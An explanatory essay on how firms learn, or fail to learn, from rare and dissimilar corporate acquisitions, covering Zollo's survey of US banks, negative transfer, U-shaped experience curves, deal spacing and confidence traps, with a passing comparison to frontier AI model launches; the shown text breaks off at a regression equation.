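# How Firms Learn, or Fail to Learn, from Rare and Dissimilar Events: Corporate Acquisitions and Frontier AI Launches

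## Why acquisitions are hard to learn from

Organizational learning is the process by which a firm changes what it does in response to experience. The best-known example is in factories, where workers repeat an operation thousands of times and each unit costs a little less than the one before. But firms also take on large tasks that are rare and never quite the same twice, such as reorganizing, hiring a new chief executive or buying another company. Some management researchers hold that repeating such a task may not make a firm better at it, and that the experience can even mislead. Corporate acquisitions, in which one firm (the acquirer) buys another (the target), have been a main test of that claim.

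In *Knowledge Codification, Process Routinization, and the Creation of Organizational Capabilities*, a doctoral dissertation on bank acquisitions, Zollo (1998) reported that US firms spent $495 billion on mergers and acquisitions in 1996, compared with $185 billion on research and development. Each acquisition is a large project whose lessons may or may not apply to the next one. The same is true of each launch of a frontier AI model, meaning a new model at or near the limit of current capability.

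### From target to combined firm

Long before any money changes hands, the acquirer screens possible targets, estimates what each is worth and opens talks. If both sides stay interested, it inspects the target's accounts, contracts, systems and staff, a step called due diligence, and the two firms settle the final terms. Bank deals also need a regulator's approval. The acquirer then combines the target's systems, products and staff with its own, which is called integration. In a bank, that means moving customer accounts onto the acquirer's computers, retraining branch staff, and deciding which deposit and loan products to keep and what to do with overlapping branches.

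In Zollo's account, two decisions shape this work. The first is how far to integrate the target. The acquirer can leave it running much as before, make its procedures more like the acquirer's, or centralize everything. The second is how much of the target to replace, especially its top managers. The two can vary separately. An acquirer may install new managers at a failed savings bank and otherwise leave it alone, or merge every system and keep the old managers.

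### The ordinary learning curve

For work that repeats often, a simple formula describes how cost falls with experience:

cost of unit n = c × n^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the first unit and b sets the speed of learning. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−b). On an "80% curve" that factor is 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2.

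A firm moves down the learning curve each time its cumulative experience doubles, however long that takes. A plant that has made 1,024 units has doubled its cumulative output ten times, and on an 80% curve its unit cost has fallen to about 11% of the first unit's cost. A firm that makes eight acquisitions in ten years has doubled its experience three times, and at the same pace it would need another ten years for the fourth doubling.

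Three doublings would still cut the cost nearly in half, so small numbers alone do not rule out learning by repetition. But the formula also assumes that the eighth unit is the same kind of thing as the first. Suppose that four of the eight deals were purchases of failing banks and four of healthy ones, and that lessons from one kind are no use for the other. The firm then has two short learning curves, and the cost on each falls only to 64. Zollo points out that theories of organizational learning tend to assume, often implicitly, that a task recurs frequently and in comparable form. Nobody knew how well learning by doing would work when neither assumption held.

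### What makes a task hard to learn

In the working paper *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, Zollo and Winter use three features of a task to predict when a firm will learn it better from written lessons than from repetition. The abstract of the published version, *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*, lists the same three. The working paper also says that the vast majority of learning studies had observed manufacturing, where all three features make learning easier.

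Frequency is how often a task occurs in a given period. Processing checks at a bank and running a high-volume production line are very frequent tasks, while searching for a chief executive is a rare one. Acquisitions are usually fairly rare, but some firms make many more than others. Among 51 banks that Zollo surveyed, five had made only one acquisition, the average was about eleven, and the most active had made more than forty.

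Heterogeneity is how much events differ from one another, and so how unfamiliar the next one looks to a firm, given its history. A factory's next unit is nearly identical to its last. A bank that buys a failed savings institution at a government auction has to turn it around, but if it next buys a healthy competitor across the street, most of the work may be merging two branch networks. The manager has to judge which lessons from the first deal apply to the second.

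Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which actions produced a result. It grows as a task involves more sub-tasks, as they depend more on one another, and as more of them run at once. On an assembly line, the steps follow in order, so an engineer can often trace a defect to the station where it arose. In an acquisition, the firm may convert computer systems, retrain staff and lose managers within the same few months. If customers then leave, any of these changes may be the reason.

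Experienced acquirers seem to have agreed little about what caused acquisitions to succeed or fail. Zollo found in interviews that, in the mid-1990s, three large banks with comparable experience handled similar deals quite differently. Banc One converted the target's information systems but never replaced its top managers, and left them so much freedom that its organization chart in 1995 listed 81 chief executives. It offered about 400 deposit products, when 20 would have been reasonable. Norwest centralized data processing and standardized its products, but typically kept the target's managers. NationsBank centralized just as much, replaced managers more readily and ran integration from headquarters. These differences don't prove that any of the banks was wrong, since their strategies may have differed, but they make it unlikely that experience had led all three to one best method.

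Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, adds a more basic difficulty, outcome ambiguity, which is uncertainty about whether the result was good or bad. A plant manager can count defective parts and time a batch, but an acquirer may have no comparable figure, even years later. It is therefore far from obvious what measure of performance a learning curve for acquisitions should use. Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, extends the point to rare strategic decisions in general.

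### The survey of US banks

Several papers on this subject rely on a single survey by Zollo of US bank holding companies (firms that own one or more banks). Its main round ended in the summer of 1996. Banking suited the survey because deregulation had set off a wave of mergers, so many banks had made repeated acquisitions within a few years. Interviews with 45 decision-makers at 12 banks shaped the questions.

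Zollo contacted the 250 largest bank holding companies, which together held over 95% of the industry's assets. Seventy had made no acquisition since 1985, and another 16 became takeover targets during the invitation period. Of the remaining 164, 51 (31%) replied. They had completed 577 acquisitions in total and included ten of the twelve largest and most active acquirers. The respondent was the head of corporate development or the acquisitions group at 25 banks, the integration coordinator at 14, the finance chief at nine, and the chief executive at three.

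Each bank filled in two forms. The first listed every bank it had ever bought, with the size and price of each deal, whether the target operated in the same local market, how healthy the target was beforehand, how far the acquirer integrated it and how many of the target's top managers the acquirer replaced. Respondents also rated how each integration had gone. The second form asked who took part at each stage of an acquisition, what the priorities were, and which checklists, manuals and computer models the bank used, with the year it created each one. Thirty banks later completed longer questionnaires about particular deals, and Zollo used 57 of those deals to check the answers to the shorter forms.

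The banks that replied were larger than the rest, though no more or less profitable. Recall is a greater worry, because one person often had to describe deals that were many years old. The sample also leaves out banks that had been acquired by others by the mid-1990s, some of which may have been poor acquirers. The sample's narrowness probably has the opposite effect, because every deal joined two banks, and lessons should carry over more easily between such deals than in a firm that buys across several industries. Zollo's 2005 paper uses the same replies, so its agreement with the dissertation is not independent confirmation. It covers only 29 banks and 167 acquisitions, mainly because its measure of heterogeneity required banks with at least five deals.

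### Four ways to score a deal

The quickest measure of an acquisition's success is the announcement return, the abnormal return on the acquirer's shares around the announcement. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return expected from a benchmark. If the acquirer's shares fall by 1% on a day when the benchmark rises by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Little else is likely to have moved the price over a day or so. But the announcement return reflects what investors expect before integration has begun. If they already think well of a frequent acquirer, its share price may include some of a deal's benefit before the deal is announced.

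Long-run abnormal returns cover enough time for integration to succeed or fail. For each month after a deal, Zollo took the acquirer's share return and subtracted the return on a portfolio of companies with similar size and market-to-book ratios, then added up the differences over 36 months. The weakness of this measure is that it also reflects whatever else happens to a bank in those three years, including other acquisitions. The study's 29 banks made 167 deals in ten years, or one per bank every 21 months on average, so the 36 months after one deal would usually include at least part of another.

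Accounting profit raises a different problem. Ideally, researchers would compare the target's own accounts before and after the purchase, but these tend to disappear once the acquirer has absorbed it. Respondents to the bank survey classed 72% of their deals as complete integrations. Zollo therefore used the change in the acquirer's return on assets (profit divided by total assets) relative to other banks in its region, from one year before the deal to three years after. A bank whose return rises from 1.0% to 1.2% while its region's rises from 1.0% to 1.1% scores +0.1 percentage points.

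A single deal has little effect on a measure like return on assets. The average target had about 8% of the acquirer's assets. Suppose both banks earn 1.0% on assets and excellent integration raises the target's profits by a quarter. The combined return on assets rises by about 0.02 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the measure across the surveyed deals was about 0.7. A study needs a great many deals to detect an effect that small, and a manager looking back at one deal could not detect it.

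The remaining measure is the managers' own ratings, which at least concern the deal itself. The survey used a scale from −2 ("many problems") to +2 ("great"), where 0 meant average compared with the bank's other acquisitions. The scores should therefore average near zero, but the mean was 0.66 for integration overall and above 0.8 for both the computer conversion and the handling of staff. The ratings agreed fairly well with more detailed answers about particular deals (a correlation of 0.62), but those answers came from inside the same banks, so they are not an independent check.

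Zollo reports a correlation of 0.063 between managers' ratings of acquisitions and 36-month abnormal stock returns, too small to distinguish from zero, and interprets this as a gap between perception and performance. That may be right, but even an accurate rating of a deal worth 8% of the acquiring bank would correlate weakly with the whole bank's share price, so the correlation doesn't show which measure is at fault. Either way, a manager who wants to know which past deals to imitate would get one answer from colleagues and another from the market.

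### How acquirers fare on average

Pooling many studies can average out some of this noise. *Meta-analyses of Post-acquisition Performance* (King, Dalton and colleagues, 2004) combined 93 studies published up to September 2002. It expressed each result as a correlation, from −1 to 1, between acquisition activity and performance, and sorted the results by how long after the announcement each study measured performance.

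| Firm and measure | Period | Correlation | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, abnormal return | Announcement day | 0.70* | 5,060 |
| Acquirer, abnormal return | Announcement day | 0.09* | 28,016 |
| Acquirer, abnormal return | Days 1–5 | 0.01 | 19,269 |
| Acquirer, abnormal return | Days 6–21 | −0.02 | 8,548 |
| Acquirer, abnormal return | Days 22–180 | −0.06* | 5,698 |
| Acquirer, abnormal return | Day 181 to 3 years | −0.10* | 25,205 |
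| Acquirer, abnormal return | Over 3 years | −0.07* | 5,966 |
| Acquirer, return on assets | 1 year | −0.09* | 1,960 |
| Acquirer, return on assets | 3 years | 0.02 | 29,050 |

*Statistically significant at p < 0.001.

The target's shareholders gain substantially on the day an acquisition is announced. The acquirer's shareholders gain a little, then lose it on average. Their losses are small, since a correlation of −0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in returns. Many of the studies also include the same companies, so there is less independent evidence than if the samples didn't overlap. Still, King and colleagues found no sign that acquisitions improve the acquirer's results after the first day. For banks, Zollo cites a review by Rhoades of 40 studies, which found neither gain nor loss on average.

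An acquirer may integrate a target well and still only earn back what it paid, so an average near zero does not mean that acquirers integrate badly. When several bidders can see what a target would be worth to them, they push up its price until most of the gain goes to the seller, which fits the gap between 0.70 and 0.09. To earn more than it paid, an acquirer has to do something with the target that rival bidders could not. Zollo suggests that skill at integration is a good candidate, because outsiders find it hard to see and therefore to price.

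Some acquirers may still have such skill. For most measures, results varied across studies by more than chance would explain, which led King and colleagues to suspect that some groups of acquirers do gain. None of the four factors they tested explained the differences: whether the acquirer was a conglomerate, whether the two businesses were related, whether the acquirer paid in cash or shares, and whether it had made acquisitions before. Prior experience had a correlation of 0.02 with the acquirer's abnormal return, but that return covered only the day of the announcement, before any integration had begun. By the time of their analysis, individual studies of experience had reported gains, losses and no effect.

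## How lessons are misapplied to the next deal, or forgotten

Studies of acquisition experience may disagree because experience helps in some deals and hurts in others. Managers who apply a lesson from one acquisition to another that it doesn't fit can do worse than managers with no lesson to apply, which researchers call negative transfer. A firm can also forget a good lesson before using it, or make another acquisition before it has worked out the lesson from the last one.

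### How negative transfer happens

Suppose a bank buys a small lender, replaces its top managers within weeks and moves its accounts onto the bank's computers. Costs fall, few customers leave, and the bank concludes that a fast takeover works. Two years later it buys another lender of the same size in the same state, with similar loans, and follows the same plan. But most of this lender's business customers came because they knew and trusted its managers, and they leave when the managers are replaced. A bank making its first acquisition might have spent a month asking why customers chose the lender, but the experienced bank didn't ask because it thought it already knew.

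This happens only when a firm notices a resemblance between deals, reuses its old routine and misses an important difference. If the deals had been similar enough, the same routine would have saved time and money, which is called positive transfer. If the bank had noticed the difference, it could have kept the managers and lost only the use of its old plan.

In *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, Langosch and Tumlinson retell the case of Philip Morris, a tobacco company that took over Miller Brewing around 1970 and integrated it successfully. In the late 1970s it bought the soft-drink maker 7-Up, which it considered reasonably similar to Miller's beers, and tried the same integration and marketing strategies. They failed, and Philip Morris gave up 7-Up after losing $25 million. The case illustrates how a firm can misapply lessons from an earlier deal, but it doesn't prove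 that experience was to blame, since a company that had never bought a brewer might have lost as much on 7-Up, or more.

### Generalization and discrimination

The best-known account of negative transfer in acquisitions is Haleblian and Finkelstein's 1999 study, *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*. It draws on behavioral learning theory, a psychological theory of how earlier events shape later responses. In that theory, generalization means applying a response learned in one situation to a similar one, and discrimination means responding differently to two situations. The psychology text *Generalization and discrimination* uses the example of a person scratched by an angry cat. An adult won't start to fear dogs as a result, but a one-year-old who can't yet tell cats from dogs might.

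No two events are identical, so experience would be useless without generalization. The psychologists Jones, Maddox and Love point out that generalization works only if one knows which features are relevant. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake may do well to compare it with snakes of similar color and markings, but judging it by its length could be disastrous.

After a single deal, an acquirer can't easily tell which features of the deal mattered to the outcome. If the target was small, local and profitable, and the deal went well, any of those features may be the reason, and the firm has no other deal to compare it with. After ten deals with different kinds of target, its managers can begin to tell which features matter. Haleblian and Finkelstein suggest that relatively inexperienced acquirers apply the lessons of early deals to later ones that are different, while more experienced acquirers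 judge which deals those lessons fit.

Differences among deals make each old lesson less likely to fit the next one, but a firm whose deals were all alike would never find out which differences matter. Even an active acquirer will see only a small part of the possible variety, since three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of target and ten give 1,024. Managers therefore have to fill most of the gaps by reasoning about why past deals turned out as they did.

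Kolev and Haleblian's *When firms learn from prior acquisition experience* cites research by Nadolska and Barkema, who found that top management teams were less likely to misapply lessons from earlier deals when their members differed in tenure and education. This may be because people with different backgrounds notice different things about a target.

### The U-shaped curve

Haleblian and Finkelstein tested their account on 449 acquisitions made between 1980 and 1992. Firms with some experience did worse than firms with none or a great deal, a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance. Acquisitions also performed better the more the target resembled the acquirer's earlier targets.

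Researchers usually look for a U-shape by adding a squared term to a regression:

performance = a + b₁x + b₂x²

Here x is the number of acquisitions the firm has already made and a is the expected performance of a first deal. The curve is U-shaped if b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive. Its slope is b₁ + 2b₂x, so it stops falling at x = −b₁/(2b₂), where the slope is zero.

In a hypothetical example with performance measured in percentage points of abnormal return, b₁ is −0.4 and b₂ is 0.025. The turning point is then 0.4/(2 × 0.025), or eight earlier acquisitions.

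| Earlier acquisitions | Predicted return compared with a first deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 |
| 8 | −1.6 |
| 12 | −1.2 |
| 16 | 0 |
| 20 | +2.0 |

A firm just past the turning point still does much worse than a beginner. On any curve of this form, performance regains its starting level only at twice the turning point, which here means sixteen acquisitions. The average bank in Zollo's survey had made about eleven. It is easy to misread the turning point as the moment when experienced firms start to outperform beginners. *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on MA performance* (2014), for instance, describes the U-shape in terms of a threshold level of experience.

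A positive b₂ also does not by itself establish a U. If performance falls steeply over the first few deals and then levels off, a quadratic will curve to fit the flat part and so predict an eventual rise, perhaps at a number of deals no firm in the sample has reached. The rising side of the U is convincing only if many firms lie on it, and very active acquirers are scarce.

### Could the same curve appear without learning?

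Firms that have made ten acquisitions differ from firms that have made one in more than experience. Weak acquirers may stop buying, which would leave mostly firms that were good at it from the start among repeat buyers. A firm may also buy the most promising target first and settle for worse ones later.

Together these two kinds of selection can produce a U-shape. Suppose there are 2,000 acquirers, half skilled and half weak. Skilled firms earn an abnormal return of 1% on every deal, weak firms lose 1%, and neither ever changes. After each deal, 10% of the skilled firms and 50% of the weak ones stop making acquisitions. Suppose also that a firm's first target adds 0.6 percentage points more to its return than any later target. The last column counts this difference as a penalty on later deals, so that the average return on first deals stays at zero.

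| Deal | Skilled firms still buying | Weak firms still buying | Average return, equal targets | Average return, better first targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 0.29% | −0.31% |
| 3 | 810 | 250 | 0.53% | −0.07% |
| 4 | 729 | 125 | 0.71% | 0.11% |

The last column falls and then rises, although no firm has learned a lesson or misapplied one. When all targets are equally good, the average only rises. So the departure of weak acquirers can explain the rise in the U but not the initial fall, which must have another cause, such as better first targets or negative transfer.

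Anand, Mulotte and Ren (2015), in *Does Experience Imply Learning?*, show how much selection can matter. They studied 437 aircraft projects that 159 firms launched between 1944 and 2000 by developing an aircraft alone, developing it jointly or making it under license. Firms with more experience with a method sold more aircraft when they used it again, but firms choose their method and presumably repeat one that has worked. To allow for this, they first modeled each firm's choice, using a factor that affected the choice but had no direct effect on sales. They then used the experience the model predicted to isolate the part of each firm's actual experience that didn't reflect its skill.

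After this adjustment, the effect of experience was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Estimates adjusted this way are usually less precise than simple ones, so learning may still have played a part, and Anand and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Aircraft launches differ from acquisitions, but firms choose to do both, and a firm that is good at integrating targets likewise has reason to make more acquisitions.

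The idea that acquirers buy their best targets first is harder to assess. Companies come up for sale at different times, so an acquirer can't rank all its future targets and start with the best. *Serial acquirers and decreasing returns* also asks why the most active acquirers go on to buy dozens or even hundreds of companies if returns keep falling from one deal to the next. Researchers disagree about who counts as a serial acquirer and how to measure the decline.

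If the harm comes from negative transfer of old lessons, it should be greatest when the new deal differs most from the earlier ones. That prediction is more specific than what either kind of selection implies. Haleblian and Finkelstein's result on similar targets fits it, and later studies have looked at particular kinds of difference.

### Experience of the wrong kind

*Understanding Acquisition Performance* (Finkelstein and Haleblian, 2002) compared the first and second acquisitions of 96 organizations. The second acquisitions did worse on average, particularly when the two targets came from different industries. An earlier working paper reported the same general pattern in 43 organizations, but it is a version of the same study and adds little independent support.

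If firms buy their best target first, the second will do worse regardless of what they learned. That alone wouldn't explain why performance drops more when the two targets are in different industries, but a firm may turn to a new industry because it has run out of good targets in the old one. It may also know too little about the new industry. Kolev and Haleblian cite several studies in which related acquisitions did better than those in industries where the acquirer had no experience. A firm that lacks a useful lesson can get the same poor result as one that applies a harmful lesson, and comparing first and second deals can't fully distinguish the two causes.

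There is better evidence that the right kind of experience helps. *Learning-by-doing* uses firms' complete acquisition histories to study acquisitions outside the acquirer's own industry. Acquirers with previous experience in the target's industry did better, especially in more uncertain industries. The study attributes their advantage to choosing targets with more to gain from the combination, and finds that it remains after allowing for the managers' own experience. The comparison is useful because every deal takes the acquirer outside its main business.

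More similarity may not always be better, however. Hayward (2002), in *When do firms learn from their acquisition experience?*, studied 214 acquisitions by 120 firms in six industries between 1990 and 1995, and found that an acquisition did best when the firm's earlier ones were moderately similar to it. This conflicts with Haleblian and Finkelstein's result only for near-identical deals, since both studies find that moderately similar targets are better preparation than very different ones. Firms whose deals have all been alike may do worse because they have had no practice at telling targets apart.

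Deals also differ in size. Ellis, Reus and colleagues (2011), in *Transfer effects in large acquisitions*, studied large purchases of related businesses within one country. Experience of earlier large, related acquisitions improved performance, while experience of small, related ones reduced it. A small target may need little more than new software and a new name. A large one has its own head office, and its managers may be able to resist changes that a small firm would accept.

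In the same study, experience with small deals did more harm when the acquirer and target differed in their products or the regions they served, but less harm when managers perceived differences in organizational culture. This is probably because managers who can see that the target is unlike their own firm are less inclined to assume that the old plan will work. Keeping the target's top managers and integrating less also helped acquirers make better use of what they had learned from small deals. Less integration leaves fewer places to apply an old routine, and the managers who stay know where it won't work.

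Selection alone doesn't easily explain these results. If weak acquirers dropped out, or if firms bought the best targets first, it isn't clear why experience with large deals should help while experience with small ones hurts. Still, firms that made only small acquisitions before attempting a large one may differ from the others in ways the study couldn't measure.

Firms can also misapply lessons from a different kind of event. *The Process of Post-Merger Integration*, a review by Graebner, Heimeriks and colleagues, describes a study by Zollo and Reuer of firms that had previously formed alliances, in which two companies cooperate but remain separate. The pattern was again U-shaped, as acquirers' performance first fell and then rose with more alliance experience. Alliance experience had a stronger effect when the acquirer managed its target much like an ally, with little integration and good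 relations between the two firms.

Langosch and Tumlinson doubt that negative transfer can make experience harmful on average. Philip Morris could easily have misjudged one deal, but firms in general are much less likely to keep doing worse as they gain experience, because they should at least discover that their experience doesn't help and stop relying on it. This argument assumes that firms can see the harm, but in a large bank's accounts, the damage from a badly chosen routine could be as hard to see as the gain from a good one. An acquirer could therefore misapply the same lesson for years, especially if past success has made it overconfident.

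### Banks that repeated their decisions

Most of this evidence comes from the results of acquisitions, so it doesn't directly show that acquirers reuse old routines. Zollo (1998), in *Strategies or Routines?*, used the survey of US banks to examine acquirers' decisions. Acquirers tended to repeat their earlier decisions on integration and on replacing top managers, whatever the features of the new target. Banks that had written down more of their knowledge also integrated targets more and were more likely to replace the targets' managers.

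For each acquisition in his dissertation, Zollo recorded whether the bank had fully integrated the target and whether it had replaced the whole top management team. He then tested how well the bank's decision three acquisitions earlier predicted the new one, controlling for the target's condition and how closely its business was related to the acquirer's. If banks had fitted each decision to the target, the earlier decision should have added little to the prediction.

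But a habit and a lasting strategy could produce the same result on this test. A bank that believes in central control will centralize its third target and its sixth, and may have thought carefully about both. Banks in the survey also changed their approach over longer periods. In 1985, 40% of them managed acquisitions with little or no integration, and by 1995 only 5% did. Over the same ten years, the share that integrated targets extensively or completely rose from 42% to 78%. An executive who had joined one very active acquirer in 1991 found 32 management information systems in use, left over from earlier acquisitions, which the bank was then trying to combine.

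Repetition was not necessarily harmful. Zollo observed that the acquirers whose integration ran most smoothly tended to follow a set routine, and the dissertation found that routines improved performance within limits. The benefit of unwritten experience depended on how similar the past deals had been to one another. The banks therefore provide evidence that acquirers reused old plans without much regard to the target, which is one part of negative transfer, but not that those plans usually failed.

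### The time between deals

Even when a lesson applies to the next deal, the acquirer needs time to work it out. Kolev and Haleblian note that managers who move straight to another deal have little chance to judge what worked in the last one. Graebner and colleagues add that integration may still be under way when the next acquisition begins. The negotiators are usually free by then, but the people responsible for integration may still be busy with the previous target. The acquirer can therefore apply lessons about choosing and pricing a target sooner than lessons about combining two firms.

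Handling several deals at once makes this worse. Graebner and colleagues cite Castellaneta and Zollo's study of private equity buyouts, in which a deal did worse when the buyer was handling more deals at the same time. The effect was larger for buyers that were buying faster and for those that had been more successful in the past.

A firm can also wait too long between acquisitions. Kolev and Haleblian point out that old conclusions may no longer apply and that the people who reached them may have left the firm. A long acquisition record can therefore be of little use. Suppose a lesson loses half its value every three years. A firm that makes one acquisition every three years will start each new deal with half the value of the lessons from its last deal, a quarter from the one before, and so on. The total never exceeds the value of the lessons from one fresh deal, however long the firm keeps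 buying. For a firm that buys once a year, the total approaches 3.8 times that value.

According to Langosch and Tumlinson, some researchers measure a firm's experience by counting only its acquisitions from the previous two years, while others count every earlier deal on record, in some cases over more than 18 years. Using the two-year window implies that a firm has completely forgotten a deal from 25 months ago, while counting every deal gives one from 15 years ago the same weight as a recent one. Some scholars also think that lessons become more useful before they fade, because a firm needs time to turn experience into skill. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same acquirers just because they define experience differently.

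Hayward found that the market responded better to a new acquisition when the firm's earlier ones were neither too recent nor too long ago. Graebner and colleagues report that the better-performing firms waited an average of 220 days between acquisitions, and Kolev and Haleblian summarize the best spacing as about six to twelve months.

The 220 days is an average for one group of firms in the early 1990s, not a recommended waiting period. It is also a short time in which to learn about integration. Graebner and colleagues cite research by Allatta and Singh in which communication between the acquirer's and target's staff peaked two years after the deal closed. A firm that bought another company every 220 days would begin three more acquisitions before that point. Hayward was mainly interested in how firms learn to select the right acquisition, and measured performance by announcement returns,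 which come before integration. So the result may show how long firms need to get better at choosing and pricing targets, and learning to integrate them may take much longer.

Laamanen and Keil (2008), in *Performance of serial acquirers*, studied the whole series of acquisitions made by each of the most active acquirers in seven US industry sectors in the 1990s. Firms that bought at a high rate did worse, and so did firms whose rate varied a lot. Six deals spread evenly over three years would therefore be easier to manage than six deals bunched into six months, followed by a long pause. Both effects were weaker for firms that were larger, had more acquisition experience or had made a broader range of acquisitions.

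This study used abnormal returns over three years, as Graebner and colleagues note, so integration had more time to affect the results than in Hayward's study. But the finding covers a busy acquirer's overall performance over a period, so we can't tell from it which deal went wrong or whether a failure to learn was the cause. The firm may have had too few people to integrate everything it bought.

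The latest evidence suggests that the intervals between acquisitions should grow over time, whereas earlier work favored even spacing. *Experience schedules* (Bingham, Kolev and colleagues) compared firms whose intervals lengthened with firms whose intervals shrank. A firm that waits four months, then eight, then twelve makes the same number of deals in two years as one that waits twelve, then eight, then four. According to UC Riverside School of Business' *Slower Company Acquisition Pace Can Boost Corporate Values* (2025), the study covered more than 5,100 acquisitions by large and mid-sized US companies from 1992 to 2012, and firms with lengthening intervals earned higher stock returns.

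Interviews with 17 senior executives in the chemical, energy and technology sectors supported the idea that longer gaps between deals leave more time to get value from each one and put less strain on the rest of the business. Kolev and Haleblian, who describe earlier work on the same question, add that longer gaps let executives develop rules and routines for later deals. If so, those rules and routines might help a firm remember its lessons over the longer gaps.

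But the link between intervals and performance may also reflect when a firm buys and what it chooses. Kolev and Haleblian report that more than half of all acquisitions in the last century took place during merger waves, and investors tend to punish firms that follow their rivals into a wave late. A firm caught up in a wave buys faster and faster, so its shrinking intervals could coincide with high prices and poor targets. A firm that slows down may have become more selective. In either case, making a hurried acquirer wait longer would not necessarily improve its results. Bingham and colleagues conclude only that lengthening intervals may improve performance.

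## How past success raises confidence faster than skill

An acquirer that leaves plenty of time between deals can still draw the wrong lesson from them and believe it more firmly with each deal. Researchers call this superstitious learning: a firm is convinced it has learned, but its conviction rests on wrong beliefs about causes or its own skill. This may help explain why bad habits last, since a firm that counts its past deals as successes sees no reason to change its methods.

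### From pigeons to firms

The idea goes back to an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. In Zollo's retelling, food dropped into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. The pigeons began to repeat what they had been doing just before the first few deliveries, such as pecking at one part of the cage or walking in circles. Because the food kept coming, a bird that walked in circles never learned that the circling made no difference. A 1987 experiment by Ono found a weaker effect in people. One reason may be that the pigeons had lost a quarter of their body weight and badly needed the food, while the people had no such need.

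Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, applied the idea to organizations, especially firms whose apparent success hardly depends on what they do. Suppose the economy is growing so fast that nine in ten bank acquisitions look successful under any integration plan. A bank that happens to replace the target's managers in its first deal will probably see that plan succeed, then repeat it with the same result. It has little reason to try keeping the managers, so it never learns whether that would have worked as well. Its routines then depend mostly on early and fairly arbitrary choices. In a slump, when every plan seems to fail, the same bank might try a new plan each time and discard a good one.

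Low targets have the same effect as a boom, because almost any plan will meet them. If a firm resets its target every year to match its latest result, whether it then beats the target is nearly random. Levitt and March also note that firms promote managers whose results were good, including some who were lucky, and that executives who have risen this way tend to overestimate how well they can control risks.

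### Counting deals as proof of skill

In these examples, managers are mainly wrong about what caused a result. Zollo adds that they may not even know whether the result was good. Managers who can't tell still want to know how skilled their firm is, and they can easily count its completed deals, so they come to treat that number as a measure of skill.

The argument depends on a narrow definition of competence, as an understanding of which decisions lead to which results. A team may convert customer accounts faster each time without learning whether fast conversion keeps customers. Another deal can raise both competence and confidence, and a confidence trap arises when confidence grows faster:

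dConfidence/dExperience > dCompetence/dExperience

Each side of the inequality is the amount that one more unit of experience adds to confidence or to competence. The two have no common unit, so the inequality illustrates the idea but gives no way to measure it.

Zollo calls the opposite case "humble learning" and gives the example of Intel's chip factories. Intel's managers aren't sure which features of a factory produce its high yields, so they copy an existing one down to the color of the walls and the size of the screws. They build excellent factories without assuming they know why the factories work. They can also measure a factory's yield, which presumably helps, because yield is a better guide to their performance than the number of factories they have built.

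A confidence trap also differs from what Levitt and March call a competency trap, in which a firm keeps using an inferior method because it has become good at it. The firm in a competency trap has real skill with that method but never gets enough practice with a better one.

Zollo uses Banc One, one of the most active acquirers in US banking, as an example of overconfidence. According to its 1997 annual report, Banc One had acquired more than 100 banking institutions since 1968. *Banc One Corporation (Abridged)*, a business-school case by Liedtka (1994), reports that by 1992 the bank's earnings per share had risen for 24 years in a row, and that the magazine *Institutional Investor* had named it "America's best-run bank" the year before. Bourgeois (2012), in *Banc One's Halcyon Days of Merger Integration*, writes that the bank treated acquisitions as an ongoing line of business.

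Banc One then ran into trouble with a bank it bought in Colorado, probably Affiliated Bankshares. According to American Banker's *Banc One Closes Deal for Affiliated of Colo*, Affiliated had $2.8 billion in assets and 43 banking centers, and Banc One paid $404 million in stock for it. Zollo, drawing on research by Szulanski, reports that the target had begun moving to new computer systems before the purchase. Banc One tried to complete that move while also converting the target to its own systems, and a long period of instability and inefficiency followed.

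Zollo suggests that Banc One was too sure of its established routines to plan for the difference. That is plausible, but negative transfer could also explain the failure without any unusual confidence, since a routine that works for a target with settled systems may fail at one that is halfway through replacing them. Banc One's strong earnings record also gave its managers more reason for confidence than the number of deals alone. One failed conversion among so many acquisitions doesn't show that they overrated their skill in general.

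### Two tests for a confidence trap

Confidence inside a firm is difficult to observe, so Zollo looks for its effects. Managers who think their past deals went well will probably search less hard for better methods and check less carefully whether an old one fits the new deal. In the weaker of his two tests, a confidence trap is present if acquisitions perform worse when managers rate their earlier ones more highly.

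That pattern could have other causes. Banks that are unhappy with their past deals may look for improvements and find them, which researchers call problem-driven search. Zollo also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two banks are equally skilled, but luck adds 10 points to one bank's first result and subtracts 10 from the other's. Luck averages zero, so we should expect the lucky bank to do 10 points worse on its next deal and the unlucky bank to do 10 points better. An observer could mistake these changes for the effects of overconfidence at one bank and hard work at the other, even though neither bank had changed.

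The stronger test is whether the negative relationship between past ratings and new results grows as a bank makes more acquisitions. It should grow if overconfidence is the cause and managers trust a long record more than a short one. If the cause is regression to the mean, it should shrink, because luck averages out over a long record. If luck typically moves one deal's result by 10 points, it moves the average of n independent deals by about 10/√n points, which is 5 for four deals and 2 for 25. Results should therefore fall back less after 25 deals than after four.

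Regression to the mean is a weaker objection to the simple test than Zollo suggests, because it can't by itself make the correlation between past success and the next result negative. In the example, both banks should expect the same ordinary result next time, so the correlation would be zero. If past success partly reflected skill, the correlation would be positive.

Problem-driven search is harder to rule out. A bank that knows its deals have gone badly may be better at fixing the problem if it has 25 deals to study, which would also make the negative relationship stronger with experience.

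### Results from the bank survey

Zollo applied both tests to his survey of US banks. The 2005 working paper covers 167 acquisitions that 29 banks made between 1986 and 1995, and measures performance by the 36-month abnormal return on the acquirer's shares. The regression is:

return = a + b₁S + b₂E + b₃C + b₄H + b₅(S × E) + b₆(S × C) + b₇(S × H) + controls + error

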